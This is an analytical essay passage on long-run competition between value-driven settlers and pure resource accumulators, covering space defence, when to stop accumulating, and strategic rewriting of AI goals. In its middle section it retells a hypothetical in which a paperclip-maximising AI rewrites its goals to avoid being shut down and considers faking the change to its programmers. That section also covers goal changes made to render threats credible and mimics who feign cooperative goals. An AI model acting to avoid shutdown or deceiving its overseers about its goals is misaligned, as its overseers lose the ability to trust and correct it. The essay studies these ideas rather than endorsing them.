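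Early in the race, a single galaxy can seed many others, so x is large and all three agents burn. This is why Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to support the frontier at first. Later, fewer descendant colonies remain to be founded, and the returns fall to almost nothing. One of the post's examples of late waste is taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would give that up well before the end, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled. By then, the Locusts gain very little from their extra effort.

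This answers most of the worry if x drops quickly from well above 1 to nearly 0. If x stays around a half for most of the race, expansionists keep gaining ground, and the Eudaimonians have to choose between losing territory and destroying what they came for. Nobody knows enough about the engineering of spaceflight near the speed of light to say which of these is closer to the truth.

The second complaint is that one can't reach an agreement with Locusts. Two settlers that want land for different purposes both lose if they race wastefully or pile up weapons, so both have reason to agree on limits. Critics argue that a Locust has no such reason, because it likes the race and the weapons. A settler can copy the Locust's arms build-up, at some loss to itself, but it can't get the Locust to agree to stop.

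This is wrong for a hoarder, though. Say a war over 100 units of land would destroy 40 and leave each side expecting 30. An even split gives each side 50. Since the hoarder wants resources, it should accept the split as readily as the Eudaimonians if it can trust them to keep to it. The complaint does apply to agents that value the expansion or the fighting itself. Critics have conceded that this is something of a cheat, since they stipulate that the rival wants for its own sake whatever one would hope to negotiate away. Such rivals are possible, but critics need a further argument to show that competition would produce them rather than hoarders.

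Morality is another possible handicap. A Locust will lie, steal and threaten, and it will adopt the most competitive strategy even if that involves a great deal of suffering. Whether a settler can copy such conduct depends on the kind of morality it has. If it weighs suffering against the land it would win, it will sometimes go ahead. If it has an absolute rule against deceit, it can't copy a deceitful strategy while it keeps the rule. But the Locust's advantage here comes from its conduct and has little to do with wanting resources for their own sake. A ruthless paperclip maximiser would have the same advantage, and an accumulator with an absolute rule against lying would not. A settler that was losing for this reason would, at most, have a case for giving up its rule, and it could still keep its goal of good lives.

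The same applies to other items on the critics' list. Some agents have frail dependants to protect, and some rivals save resources by not caring whether their descendants' values drift. Less reflective agents may also start sooner, which can decide the race. If two civilisations 10 light-years apart expand at close to the speed of light, and one launches more than about ten years after the other, its rival arrives before it has left home. A civilisation that wanted to spend a century thinking about what makes a life good would lose everything beyond its own star. It could instead launch probes at once, as its hastier rival does, and send their orders later. It would lose very little by doing this, so long as the probes still obey when the orders arrive. The choice is harder if some of its citizens think that nobody should launch before the thinking is done.

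So accumulators probably have some advantages that others can copy only by giving up some of what they value. This makes imitation a worse option, but becoming an accumulator still scores zero by the settler's present goal.

### Whether settlers can hold what they take

The Eudaimonians' plan becomes dangerous when they stop expanding and start spending their resources, because the neighboring Locusts will still be putting everything they have into growth, and perhaps into weapons. If attackers have the advantage in space, the Eudaimonians can never safely stop expanding.

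Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that defenders would have the advantage. Millidge imagines a war between civilisations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, each commanding the energy of its whole galaxy. Their lasers could vaporise a planet almost at once and without warning. But attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars, whose orbits are predictable, but would mostly miss habitats that changed course at random.

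Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. If the attackers fired them at 90% of light speed, defenders who saw the launch would have up to 250,000 years to prepare. The defenders could use a laser to push each projectile slightly off course, so that it missed its target and flew into empty space. This takes far less energy than the launch did. Invasion ships have to slow down at the end of the journey, which makes them easy to spot for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources on the war than it could gain by settling what was left of the defender's galaxy.

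Rob Wiblin, who presented this analysis in a 2026 video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, infers that each galaxy would mostly stay with whoever settled it first. Even a paperclip maximiser would end up with fewer paperclips by invading its neighbours than by converting and defending its own galaxy. A hoarder should reason the same way, but an expansionist might not. Millidge allows that an attacker might go to war for ideological reasons even if it lost more than it gained, and an agent that counts the territory it reaches but ignores the resources it uses to get there seems to fit that description. The defence has to be strong enough to defeat such an attacker, because the prospect of losses won't deter it.

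Strong defences also make the initial race more important. If nobody can take a galaxy once someone else has settled it, according to Wiblin, a land grab lasting a few million years fixes who owns what for the rest of time. The Eudaimonians can relax afterwards, but they can't take galaxies that a faster rival settled first.

Even on this account, staying safe means using resources less efficiently. Millidge's well-prepared defenders take hydrogen out of the stars and live in billions of scattered habitats on shifting orbits, because lasers could hit them if they gathered around stars. An online critic of the case for defence thought the loss of efficiency might be large, because the most productive structures may be too big to dodge attacks. The Eudaimonians would then keep their territory but couldn't put it to its best use.

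Others doubt that anyone can forecast such a war. Readers of Wiblin's piece on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would happen if one civilisation had a billion years' head start and swamped its neighbour's defences. One of them compared the analysis to early ideas about aeroplanes, which people pictured as boats in the sky. Millidge doesn't claim to be a physicist and sets aside wormholes and faster-than-light travel, because if those are possible, "all bets are off". The reasoning about distance and delay seems sound for wars between galaxies, but the two settlers started 10 light-years apart. Over that distance an attacker's information is at most about 20 years old when its laser arrives, so the defender loses most of the advantage from delay.

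One participant in an online discussion of Locusts thought it about 80% likely that defence beats attack in most respects, and therefore estimated that doing nothing about Locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value. The main reason given was that things in space are far apart and slow to reach, so whoever gets to some resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what they are worth. Other participants asked for more argument and got little. The estimate assumes that nearly all of the future's value is lost if attackers have the advantage and nearly all of it is safe if they don't. It also leaves out whatever Locusts would gain by being faster in the initial race for resources.

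The same commenter separately listed vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter thought it about 40% likely that agents in our universe could trigger it. If so, an agent with very few resources could ruin everyone, and a settler that copied the strategy would have nothing left to spend. Most accumulators wouldn't use it either, because it gains no one any territory.

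### When the spending starts

Even if the Eudaimonians keep pace and can defend what they have, they still have to stop accumulating at some point, and it may never seem like the right time. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Unlike ordinary fine wine, which eventually goes bad, a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. When should its owner drink it?

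Whatever day the owner picks to drink the wine, waiting one more day would have been better. But an owner who always waits when waiting is better never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day, including the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this kind of situation a dynamic choice problem. The would-be author who keeps taking days off also faces a dynamic choice problem.

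A settler whose land keeps growing has the same problem. If waiting a century always lets it support two hundred good lives instead of one hundred, it has a reason to wait in every century. An agent that waits forever scores zero by its own goal and behaves exactly like an agent that has fully converted to pure accumulation, even if it sincerely intends to spend the land on good lives.

A fixed end date solves the puzzle. If the wine stops improving after 30 years, the owner should drink it then, and can plan to do so from the beginning. In Shulman's scenario, cosmic expansion sets the date. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, further expansion gains nothing, and the Eudaimonians can turn to welfare without giving anything up. The limit on how far probes can travel therefore keeps tiny handicaps from becoming decisive and also gives the imitator a point at which to stop imitating.

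The risk of losing everything can also give an agent a date to start spending, but not always an early one. Suppose that a settler's territory grows with the cube of time and that each year it has a small chance h of losing everything. Its expected holdings in year t are then proportional to t³e^(−ht), which is greatest when t = 3/h. If h is one in a billion, the settler should start spending after 3 billion years. Its chance of lasting that long is e^(−3), or about 5%. A settler that cares only about the expected number of good lives should accept those odds, though many people would think it had waited too long. If holdings instead grow exponentially, at a rate g higher than h, the expected value of waiting keeps rising forever, even as the chance that anything survives falls towards zero.

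However, the Eudaimonians don't all have to wait until the same date to start living good lives. The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a comment on Shulman's post that a civilisation with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the resources that nobody had burned. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use each settled system only after it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Good lives would then begin near home while the outermost probes were still travelling. Hanson added that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control".

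The reply under the post was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That seems right about temptation, since a probe that keeps its original goal won't spend early out of impatience. The reply is less reassuring about the risk of waiting too long. A perfectly patient machine would keep waiting for EverBetter Wine to improve, so its designers have to tell it when to stop waiting as well as when to hold back. They also have to hope that the instruction survives billions of years of copying, though Shulman expects error-correcting codes to make serious mutations far rarer than they are in living things.

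A settler may have reason to keep waiting even after every galaxy has an owner. The discussion under Shulman's post mentions the possibility of extracting a star system's energy slowly, over trillions of years, because computers can do more with the same energy when their surroundings are colder. A settler that planned to run good lives on computers could then create more of them by waiting. If it feared attack in the meantime, it could use the energy quickly and create fewer lives, though still far more than if it had converted into a pure accumulator.

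## The case for rewriting goals that rivals can see

The Eudaimonians' plan works against a rival that reacts only to what they do. If the rival can also see their goals, acting like an accumulator might not be enough, and the losing settler could have a reason to change its own goals.

### Wanting something else on purpose

The idea that people can gain by limiting their own choices predates the literature on AI. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but hopes to get it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he simply says that $16,000 is his limit, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The bet doesn't change his goals, but any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than he thinks the house is worth. The seller has to accept $16,000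 or lose the sale.

The trick can fail. The seller might pay the third party a little to cancel the bet. Or the buyer and the seller might each mail a binding offer before receiving the other's, leaving them with two incompatible prices and no sale.

A threat that would hurt both sides is also hard to make credible, because the other side knows in advance that the threatener will have no reason to carry it out once it has failed. Schelling suggests that the threatener could pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage, but thinks this option is "most readily available to the truly revengeful". Someone who can't pretend convincingly might therefore do better by really wanting revenge.

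Parfit (1984) describes a more desperate case in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the father opens his safe. Opening it probably won't save them, because the robber doesn't want to leave witnesses. The father drinks a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because taking the drug was rational even though what the father does under its influence is irrational.

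The philosopher David Gauthier drew a stronger conclusion about ordinary promises, in an argument that Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) sets out and attacks. If people know that someone breaks promises whenever it pays, they will leave him out of agreements that would have benefited him. He would do best to seem trustworthy and cheat in secret, but Gauthier thought that most of us are too easy to read for that. So it is in his interest to become someone who really keeps promises. Gauthier inferred that keeping them is rational too, even when it makes the person worse off.

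Parfit rejects the last step. In his example, two people who can't deceive each other share a desert island, and one has a bomb. He turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, which makes the other his slave. She can free herself by visibly turning into someone who always ignores threats, and it is rational for her to do so. Then, in a lapse of attention, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she ignores the threat, as she is now disposed to do, they both die. Parfit thinks ignoring it would be irrational, even though it was rational to acquire the disposition.

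Parfit and Gauthier agree that it can be rational to make oneself into a different sort of agent. In the coconut case, they disagree about how to judge what that agent does later. The losing settler doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, because it judges conversion by its present goal and so only has to predict what the converted agent would do.

Someone who becomes trustworthy may still have the same final goals, but MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues for changing those goals. Suppose a nuclear power wants as little harm as possible, but will be attacked unless its enemy expects it to retaliate. Retaliation would only add to the harm, so the enemy doesn't expect it. MacIntosh's solution is for the country to start wanting retaliation for its own sake. It adopts this want in order to deter attack, but because it no longer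 values retaliation only as a deterrent, it would still want to retaliate if deterrence failed. MacIntosh would limit the want to retaliation against attackers that the country's readiness to retaliate could have deterred.

### Why not just act differently?

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, apply this reasoning to advanced AI systems. They give three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which such a system would want to change its utility function:

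1. It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition is the familiar decision rule, and it is enough by itself. The other two describe when an agent is likely to meet the first. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would not meet the second condition and would have no reason to change its goals.

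But the first condition looks impossible to meet, by the most general form of the imitator's argument. Let π be the best way to behave by the old function U, and π′ the best way to behave by the new function. If π′ gets better results than π as measured by U, then π wasn't the best behaviour by U, and the agent can adopt π′ and keep U.

A referee raised this objection in a report that the journal published alongside *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. A preprint from January 2020 does not answer it. In the published version, Miller and colleagues reply that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing U. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that can read utility functions. He will shoot the agent, and then destroy everything that has value under U, unless the agent changes its function. The agent cannot satisfy him by changing only its outward behaviour, because he can see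 whether it still has U.

Let V(b, g) be how well U is served when the agent behaves in way b and others can see that its goal is g. If others don't react to g, the agent should pick the best b and keep U. If they do react, it should compare V(b_U, U) with V(b_g, g), where b_g is what an agent with goal g would do. Behaving as b_g usually serves U less well than behaving as b_U, so adopting g makes sense only if others treat the agent enough better to make up for the difference. Everitt and colleagues' theorem leaves out the case where others react to the goal.

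The referee accepted the example of the gunman but doubted that it supported any general claim. This worry seems fair, because the gunman objects to the goal itself, whereas most competitors would care about a goal only because it helps them predict what an agent will do.

Miller and colleagues begin their paper with a story that is closer to the usual case. A paperclip maximiser reaches roughly human intelligence, and its programmers consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. It considers faking the change but decides that it would probably get caught. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity in general and makes its code easier to read. When it becomes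 powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. The change was still worth making by its original standard, because it would have made no paperclips if the programmers had turned it off.

### Alice and the hundred dollars

The simplest game in the paper has two steps. Alice plays Nice or Mean, and the AI then decides whether to reward her. With invented figures, Nice gives the AI 10 points and takes 1 from Alice, and the reward transfers 3 points from the AI to Alice. The AI would give up 3 points to get 10, but once Alice has played Nice, it has nothing to gain by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, so the AI gets 0.

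Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 4. Paying the reward becomes the better choice, so Alice believes the promise. The AI ends up with a utility of 7 by its old function and never incurs the new penalty. The same change would make its threats believable, and a threat that works takes less from the AI than a promise because the AI never has to carry it out.

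A reputation for honesty can partly substitute for a change of goal. But Miller and colleagues argue that reputations would be weaker among agents that can rewrite themselves, because an agent that had lost its reputation could regain trust by modifying its goals. And if everyone knows that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious. They compare this to a spell that forces the speaker to tell the truth. Once people know about the spell, anyone who enters a business negotiation without casting it looks less trustworthy than they would have before.

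An agent can also get a larger share by changing its goals. Two agents have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. If one visibly acquires a goal that makes anything below $80 intolerable, the other will probably accept $20. But if both acquire that goal, they get nothing. The payoffs to the agent choosing its goal are as follows, assuming two ordinary agents split the money evenly.

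| The agent's goal | Partner wants as much as it can get | Partner insists on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Get as much as it can | $50 | $20 |
| Insist on 80% | $80 | $0 |

Insisting earns more than not insisting if few others insist. Suppose agents meet at random and a fraction q of them insist on 80%. Insisting then earns 80(1 − q) dollars on average, and not insisting earns 50(1 − q) + 20q. These are equal when q is 60%, and everyone then averages $32. They would all have had $50 if nobody could change goals. Each change was rational when the agent made it, but the agents as a group are worse off by their original standards.

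Being verifiably honest can also hurt an agent. In another of the paper's games, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. The honest AI loses 50 on average, whereas a known liar loses 20 every time. An agent choosing which goals to display therefore has to know a lot about the games it will play.

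### How well could rivals read a goal?

All of this depends on the third condition. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show others its code, or that a group of AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. An agent's actions would also reveal its goals, because hiding them completely would require acting against them or at random, and either would make the agent worse at achieving them. An AI spread across light-years might reveal more, since it would have more trouble coordinating its pretence.

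The second referee doubted this because if an agent can edit its utility function, what others see today may not help them predict what it will do tomorrow. Miller and colleagues responded by adding to the paper that others could partly predict the changes, since the changes are meant to influence them. This only partly answers the objection. Alice can predict that the AI will want to look trustworthy when it next needs her, but she needs to know what it will want when payment is due.

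If a visible goal brings good treatment, other agents will try to fake it. In some economic models, unselfish preferences benefit those who hold them because others can see them. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that these results are vulnerable to mimics, which signal a preference for cooperation and then cheat those who cooperate, getting the benefits of the preference without the sacrifices it requires. The imitating settler is such a mimic if it pretends to have converted, so the argument for real conversion gets stronger as fakes become easier to detect. But rivals must be able to tell real converts from fakes, because the settler gains nothing by converting if they merely become suspicious of everyone.

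### When being slightly worse means death

The changes discussed so far are small additions to a goal, such as an aversion to breaking promises. Miller and colleagues argue that extreme competition could push an AI to give up almost everything it cares about. They define a hyper-competitive environment as one in which many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive, and any AI slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. The AIs all have access to the same technology, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

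In their example, every AI meets a randomly chosen partner each day and plays a game like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The partners can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other utility functions that commit each to cooperate if the other does. An AI devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others in this way and leaves 1 − p for its other goals. The resources it wins each day increase with p. If many of the AIs are struggling to survive, p should approach one.

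An AI can give up its old goal in small steps. Suppose that to survive each round, every AI has to give up 1% of the weight its old goal still has. Each time, it must choose between keeping 99% of what remains and death, so giving up the 1% is rational by its old goal. After 100 rounds the old goal has about 37% of its original weight, and after 500 it has less than 1%. Miller and colleagues compare this to an exercise one of them gives game theory students, in which Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's food and offers to free 70% of its people from the need to eat. He will choose those who have mutilated themselves the most. Unless the citizens can agree on a limit, nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves to a point just short of it.

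The argument needs all four of its conditions, and the second is very hard to satisfy. If Millidge is right that a settled galaxy is easy to defend, a settler that is slightly worse at winning allies will have fewer allies but won't die. Miller and colleagues made a stronger claim in their preprint than in the published paper. In January 2020, they wrote that an AI in such an environment would abandon almost its entire original function, and by December they had added the qualifier "under certain plausible conditions".

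It's also doubtful that resources keep increasing with p all the way to one. In the game with Alice, the AI needed its penalty for breaking a promise to exceed the 3 it would save by doing so, and a penalty of 300 would have worked no better than one of 4. Miller and colleagues answer that if half of Bill's utility function is about not betraying his friends, and 51% of Cindy's is, you should choose Cindy as a friend, other things being equal. That is reasonable if the temptation to betray a friend may turn out to be enormous. But if there is a limit to what anyone could gain by betrayal, then past some point Cindy's extra 1% makes no difference, and both can keep the rest of their goals.

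### Whether the survivors would want only resources

Even if p does approach one, the surviving AIs would not necessarily be pure accumulators. They would have utility functions that help them get resources by influencing others, and such a function might not value resources at all. Miller and colleagues describe changes such as an aversion to breaking promises or giving in to blackmail, a desire for revenge, and concern for one's allies. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make green paperclips to hurt it and so serve its original goal.

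Being seen to want resources for their own sake may even be a disadvantage. In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, Macintosh (1993) imagines someone who has many marbles and is tired of defending them from a neighbour who wants as many as possible. The owner offers the neighbour five marbles if he comes to want exactly five, and none if he stays greedy. It is rational for the neighbour to become less acquisitive. The same may be true of settlers, since anyone choosing an ally would prefer one that doesn't want all their land. In a sharing game described in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), players who visibly care about others give away more than selfish players would, and this leads their partners to share more too.

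A visible hunger for land would sometimes help an agent. A settler that will fight to the last for every acre is an unattractive target, and an agent that insists on 80% gets more than its neighbours as long as few of them insist too. But both could get these results from a narrower goal, such as hating to give up what they have. Full conversion would be worthwhile only if a powerful rival demanded it. A Locust that wants all the land for itself has no reason to demand this, since it would rather have neighbours who want less. A Locust that wants expansion, no matter who does the expanding, might demand it.

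The second referee doubted that utility functions would converge. In a harsh environment, AIs might come to behave alike and still want different things, as the Eudaimonians and Locusts do for most of their race. The first referee thought that strategic changes could just as well make goals more varied, or keep them changing forever. Miller and colleagues then stressed that convergence is only a possibility, and gave the example of two utility functions, Aggressive and Passive. An Aggressive agent does best against a Passive one because it gets its way, but two Aggressive agents waste resources on fighting, which is the worst outcome for both. The population therefore settles into a mixture of the two, as it does when 60% of agents insist on $80.

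The AIs might also agree to cap p. If they all promised to keep at least half the weight on their original goals, none would gain an advantage and all would keep more of what they care about. Because they can see each other's goals, cheating is easier to spot, which helps such an agreement last. But an AI could still cheat by changing its goals in a way that only one neighbour can see, to win that neighbour over.

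The first referee also pointed out that if competition makes all the AIs want nearly the same thing, they should find it easy to stop competing, and then the fourth condition no longer holds. Miller and colleagues reply that this depends on which goal the AIs come to share. Two AIs that both want paperclips to exist can work together, but two that each want their own survival have opposed interests, even though their utility functions are written the same way. Pure accumulators could be of either kind. If each wants the land for itself, converging on that goal brings them no closer to an agreement.

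### How much of the old goal survives

Miller and colleagues think the weight on the original goal would probably never fall to zero, because the AI makes each change to get more paperclips, and a future self that didn't care about paperclips wouldn't make any. In their story, the AI ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of the weight, but by then it is so rich that the resources it spends on them could have given trillions of people long and happy lives. A settler that kept only 1% of its concern for good lives, and gained a thousand times as much territory as a result, might count that as a great success.

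However, 1% of the weight in a utility function doesn't always mean 1% of the resources. Suppose an AI scores outcomes by adding 0.01 for each unit it spends on good lives and 0.99 for each unit it spends on influence. It will spend everything on influence, because each unit adds more to its score there. The old goal gets a steady share only if extra influence becomes less valuable as the AI acquires more, or if the new utility function explicitly reserves resources for the old goal. The earlier table, in which a goal with one-fifth weight received 20 units out of 100, relies on one of these conditions. A settler planning a partial conversion should therefore choose the shape of the new function as carefully as the weights.

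The old goal might also survive in other agents. The first referee pointed out that if a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt half of the other's goal, the total concern for paperclips stays the same, and Miller and colleagues added a section on this "conservation of preferences". This is the most favourable case for giving up one's goal, because if enough neighbours adopt the goal of good lives in exchange, the settler could in principle drop it and still see it served. But preferences are conserved only when agents trade them. If the settler adopts an aversion to giving in to blackmail, it cares less about good lives, and no other agent cares more about them in return.

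### The ratchet

An agent that changes its goal more than once faces another danger, because it judges each change by the goal it has at the time. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the same two AIs. To seal an alliance, both change their utility functions to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, because each expects to do better by its original goal. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their current utility function the extra thumbtacks more than make up for having no paperclips.

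With invented numbers, the former paperclip maximiser's decisions look like this.

| Option | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by first goal | Score by second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Join the alliance, then fight the third AI | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Join the alliance, then accept the third AI's goal | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The agent joined the alliance because it expected peace and 60 paperclips, rather than the 40 it could have made alone. When the threat arrives, it uses its second goal to compare 30 with 50, and gives in. It has now voluntarily changed its goal twice, each time rationally, and wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

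MacIntosh accepts this consequence. In another version of the marbles case, the neighbour gets five marbles only if he comes to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks the neighbour should agree, since doing so satisfies his present want. He also thinks that if another change would later serve the new hatred better, the neighbour should make that change too, because rational agents choose by the preferences they have at the time. The settler can agree and still want to prevent the later change, since that change will set back its present goal.

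As a remedy, Miller and colleagues propose adding a clause to the new utility function. When the paperclip maximiser adopts its second goal, it also gives itself an enormous penalty for making any later change that would be worse by its first goal. It would then compare 30 with 0 and refuse the third AI's demand. If it adds such a clause every time, it will only make changes that are improvements by every goal it has had. The clause might prevent the threat, because there is no point in threatening an agent that is known to ignore threats. But it could also lead to a war that the agent would otherwise have avoided.

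The clause may undermine the trust that the change was meant to gain. The first self might want to stop later selves from adding their own restrictions, since these could block a change that would serve the first goal. Its allies want such restrictions, because a thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust a new fondness for thumbtacks if the next rewrite can easily erase it.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with the argument about extreme competition. Under it, an AI can give up 99% of its old goal to avoid death, because a small chance of paperclips is better than none. But the AI has no reason to give up the last fraction, since surviving without the goal yields no more paperclips than dying. If even the slightest disadvantage is fatal, rivals without the clause will abandon their old goals entirely and outlive it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the clause conflicts somewhat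 with their other scenarios, including the gradual fading of the paperclip goal in their opening story.

### Getting the trust without changing the goal

Alice only needs to be sure that the AI will pay, which doesn't require a change in its goals. The AI could put the reward in escrow, so that a third party hands it over if she plays Nice. It would still end up with 7, and the arrangement would expire when the game was over. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow, assurance contracts and legal contracts among the devices that could enforce commitments by AI agents, through either existing human institutions or new ones built for the purpose. The buyer's bet on the house price serves the same purpose in a bargain. In each case the agent changes its incentives but keeps its final goal, so there is no ratchet and no later self with different aims.

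The castle's defender could also use a commitment. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that an informed AI that always tries to help a defender can leave the defender worse off than with no AI. In one game, the attacker anticipates that the AI will privately tell the defender what it has observed, and so switches to a different attack. The AI has the right goal and doesn't need another. It would do no harm if it could commit beforehand to sending messages that carry no information.

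Two civilisations racing between the stars may have no court to enforce their contracts, but they could try to use software to make binding commitments. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes program equilibrium, in which agents commit themselves to their source code and inspect one another's programs before they interact. A settler could then run a program that cooperates with any neighbour whose program will cooperate in return. The method may fail if agents can't inspect all the code or can alter it afterwards. Agents can also use it, like visible goals, to make threats, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an ability to make credible commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship.

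The first referee thought a different decision procedure could undermine the whole argument. An agent that follows updateless decision theory follows the rule that would have had the best results by its own goal, counting how others respond to the rule, rather than choosing the best act once Alice has played Nice. "Reward Alice if she plays Nice" scores 7 and "never reward her" scores 0, so the agent rewards her, although by then doing so gains it nothing. It behaves like the modified AI without changing its own utility function. The referee argued that in at least some of these situations, agents would rather adopt this procedure than new goals. Miller and colleagues chose not to discuss it.

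That omission is a serious gap in their argument, but updateless decision theory doesn't handle every case. Alice still has to be able to see that the AI reasons this way. The gunman with the scanner wants U removed and won't accept good conduct instead, so an updateless agent would have to rewrite itself too, unless he had stayed away because he knew it wouldn't give in to threats. And anyone who agrees with Parfit about the coconut will say that following the best rule can be irrational once doing so has become disastrous.

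Changing the goal would still have an advantage if rivals could verify a utility function more easily than a contract or a decision procedure, but it isn't obvious that they could. The second referee objects that an agent able to edit its goals may have different ones tomorrow, which resembles the worry about code that changes after inspection. To be believed, a settler that changed its goal would have to show both that it has the new goal and that it can no longer change it. A settler that can lock in a goal, and prove that it has, could probably lock in a promise instead.

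## The case that selection decides, whatever agents choose

In every argument so far, the settler's choice has determined what becomes of its goal. According to the argument from selection, that choice matters very little, because the agents that gain resources fastest will eventually hold most of them.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, illustrates this with uploads, people whose minds run on computers after a machine has scanned their brains in detail. Uploads might begin to outsource their thinking, first renting an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, and later hiring an executive module that reads their goals and manages their affairs. Some might prefer to do things for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient and lose ground to those that outsource. The result could be a rich and very advanced society with nobody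 conscious in it. Or the workers might stay conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because anyone who stops for music or friendship falls behind.

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and pastimes "eudaemonic". Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, which do whatever makes their type spread. Bostrom argues that we have no good grounds for assuming the maximisers won't win, but he does not predict that they will.

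A fitness-maximiser is defined by how it behaves, not by what it wants, so it need not be a pure accumulator. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose women have nine children on average. They oppose all birth control and see a large family as a sign of God's blessing. They have spread quickly, but they may not want growth for its own sake. The type that wins a long contest could be more like the Hutterites than the Locusts.

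### Two ways to lose

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources and die out, as species usually do. Or they could survive forever, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect themselves from much richer maximisers in the long run, but thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they could. The maximisers would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect only what somebody already owned, and the maximisers, being faster, would reach most of the rest first.

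A shrinking share isn't always a loss, though. Bostrom allows that property-owning robots with no feelings could benefit eudaemonic agents by making the whole economy bigger. If the settler would have 100 units in a world of its own, it is better off with 5% of a 10,000-unit world shared with robots, which gives it 500. It loses only when its rivals take something it would otherwise have had, such as unclaimed territory, since the amount within reach is fixed.

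### Why a few are enough

It doesn't help much if nearly everyone chooses the eudaemonic life. Suppose that maximisers start with a share s of all resources and grow faster than everyone else by d per period. They will hold half of everything after

ln((1 − s)/s) / d

periods. If they start with a millionth and d is 1%, this takes about 1,400 periods. If they start with a billionth, it takes about 2,100. Making them a thousand times rarer delays them by only half as long again.

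The periods could also be short, since uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom suggests that their population might double in days or less. He thinks the minority already exists, because some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to spread faster. It is hard to see a practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

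But the argument depends heavily on d, which may be tiny for a settler that imitates the Locusts. If the settler's goal slowed its growth by only a trillionth a year, the handicap Shulman guessed for probes, Locusts starting with a millionth of the resources would need 14 trillion years to reach half. That is about a thousand times the present age of the universe.

Bostrom mentions such imitators only in passing, saying that some eudaemonic agents might survive a struggle for resources, but only by losing their eudaemonic inclinations or keeping them "perpetually suppressed". The difference matters if the struggle ever ends, because agents that have only suppressed their inclinations can act on them again.

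Competition has already changed how people live without anyone choosing the result. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they had more people when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, an outcome that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

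The example supports the claim that competition can force a way of life on people who would rather live differently, but it doesn't show that competition changes what they ultimately want. As far as anyone knows, farmers cared about their children and their own comfort much as hunter-gatherers had.

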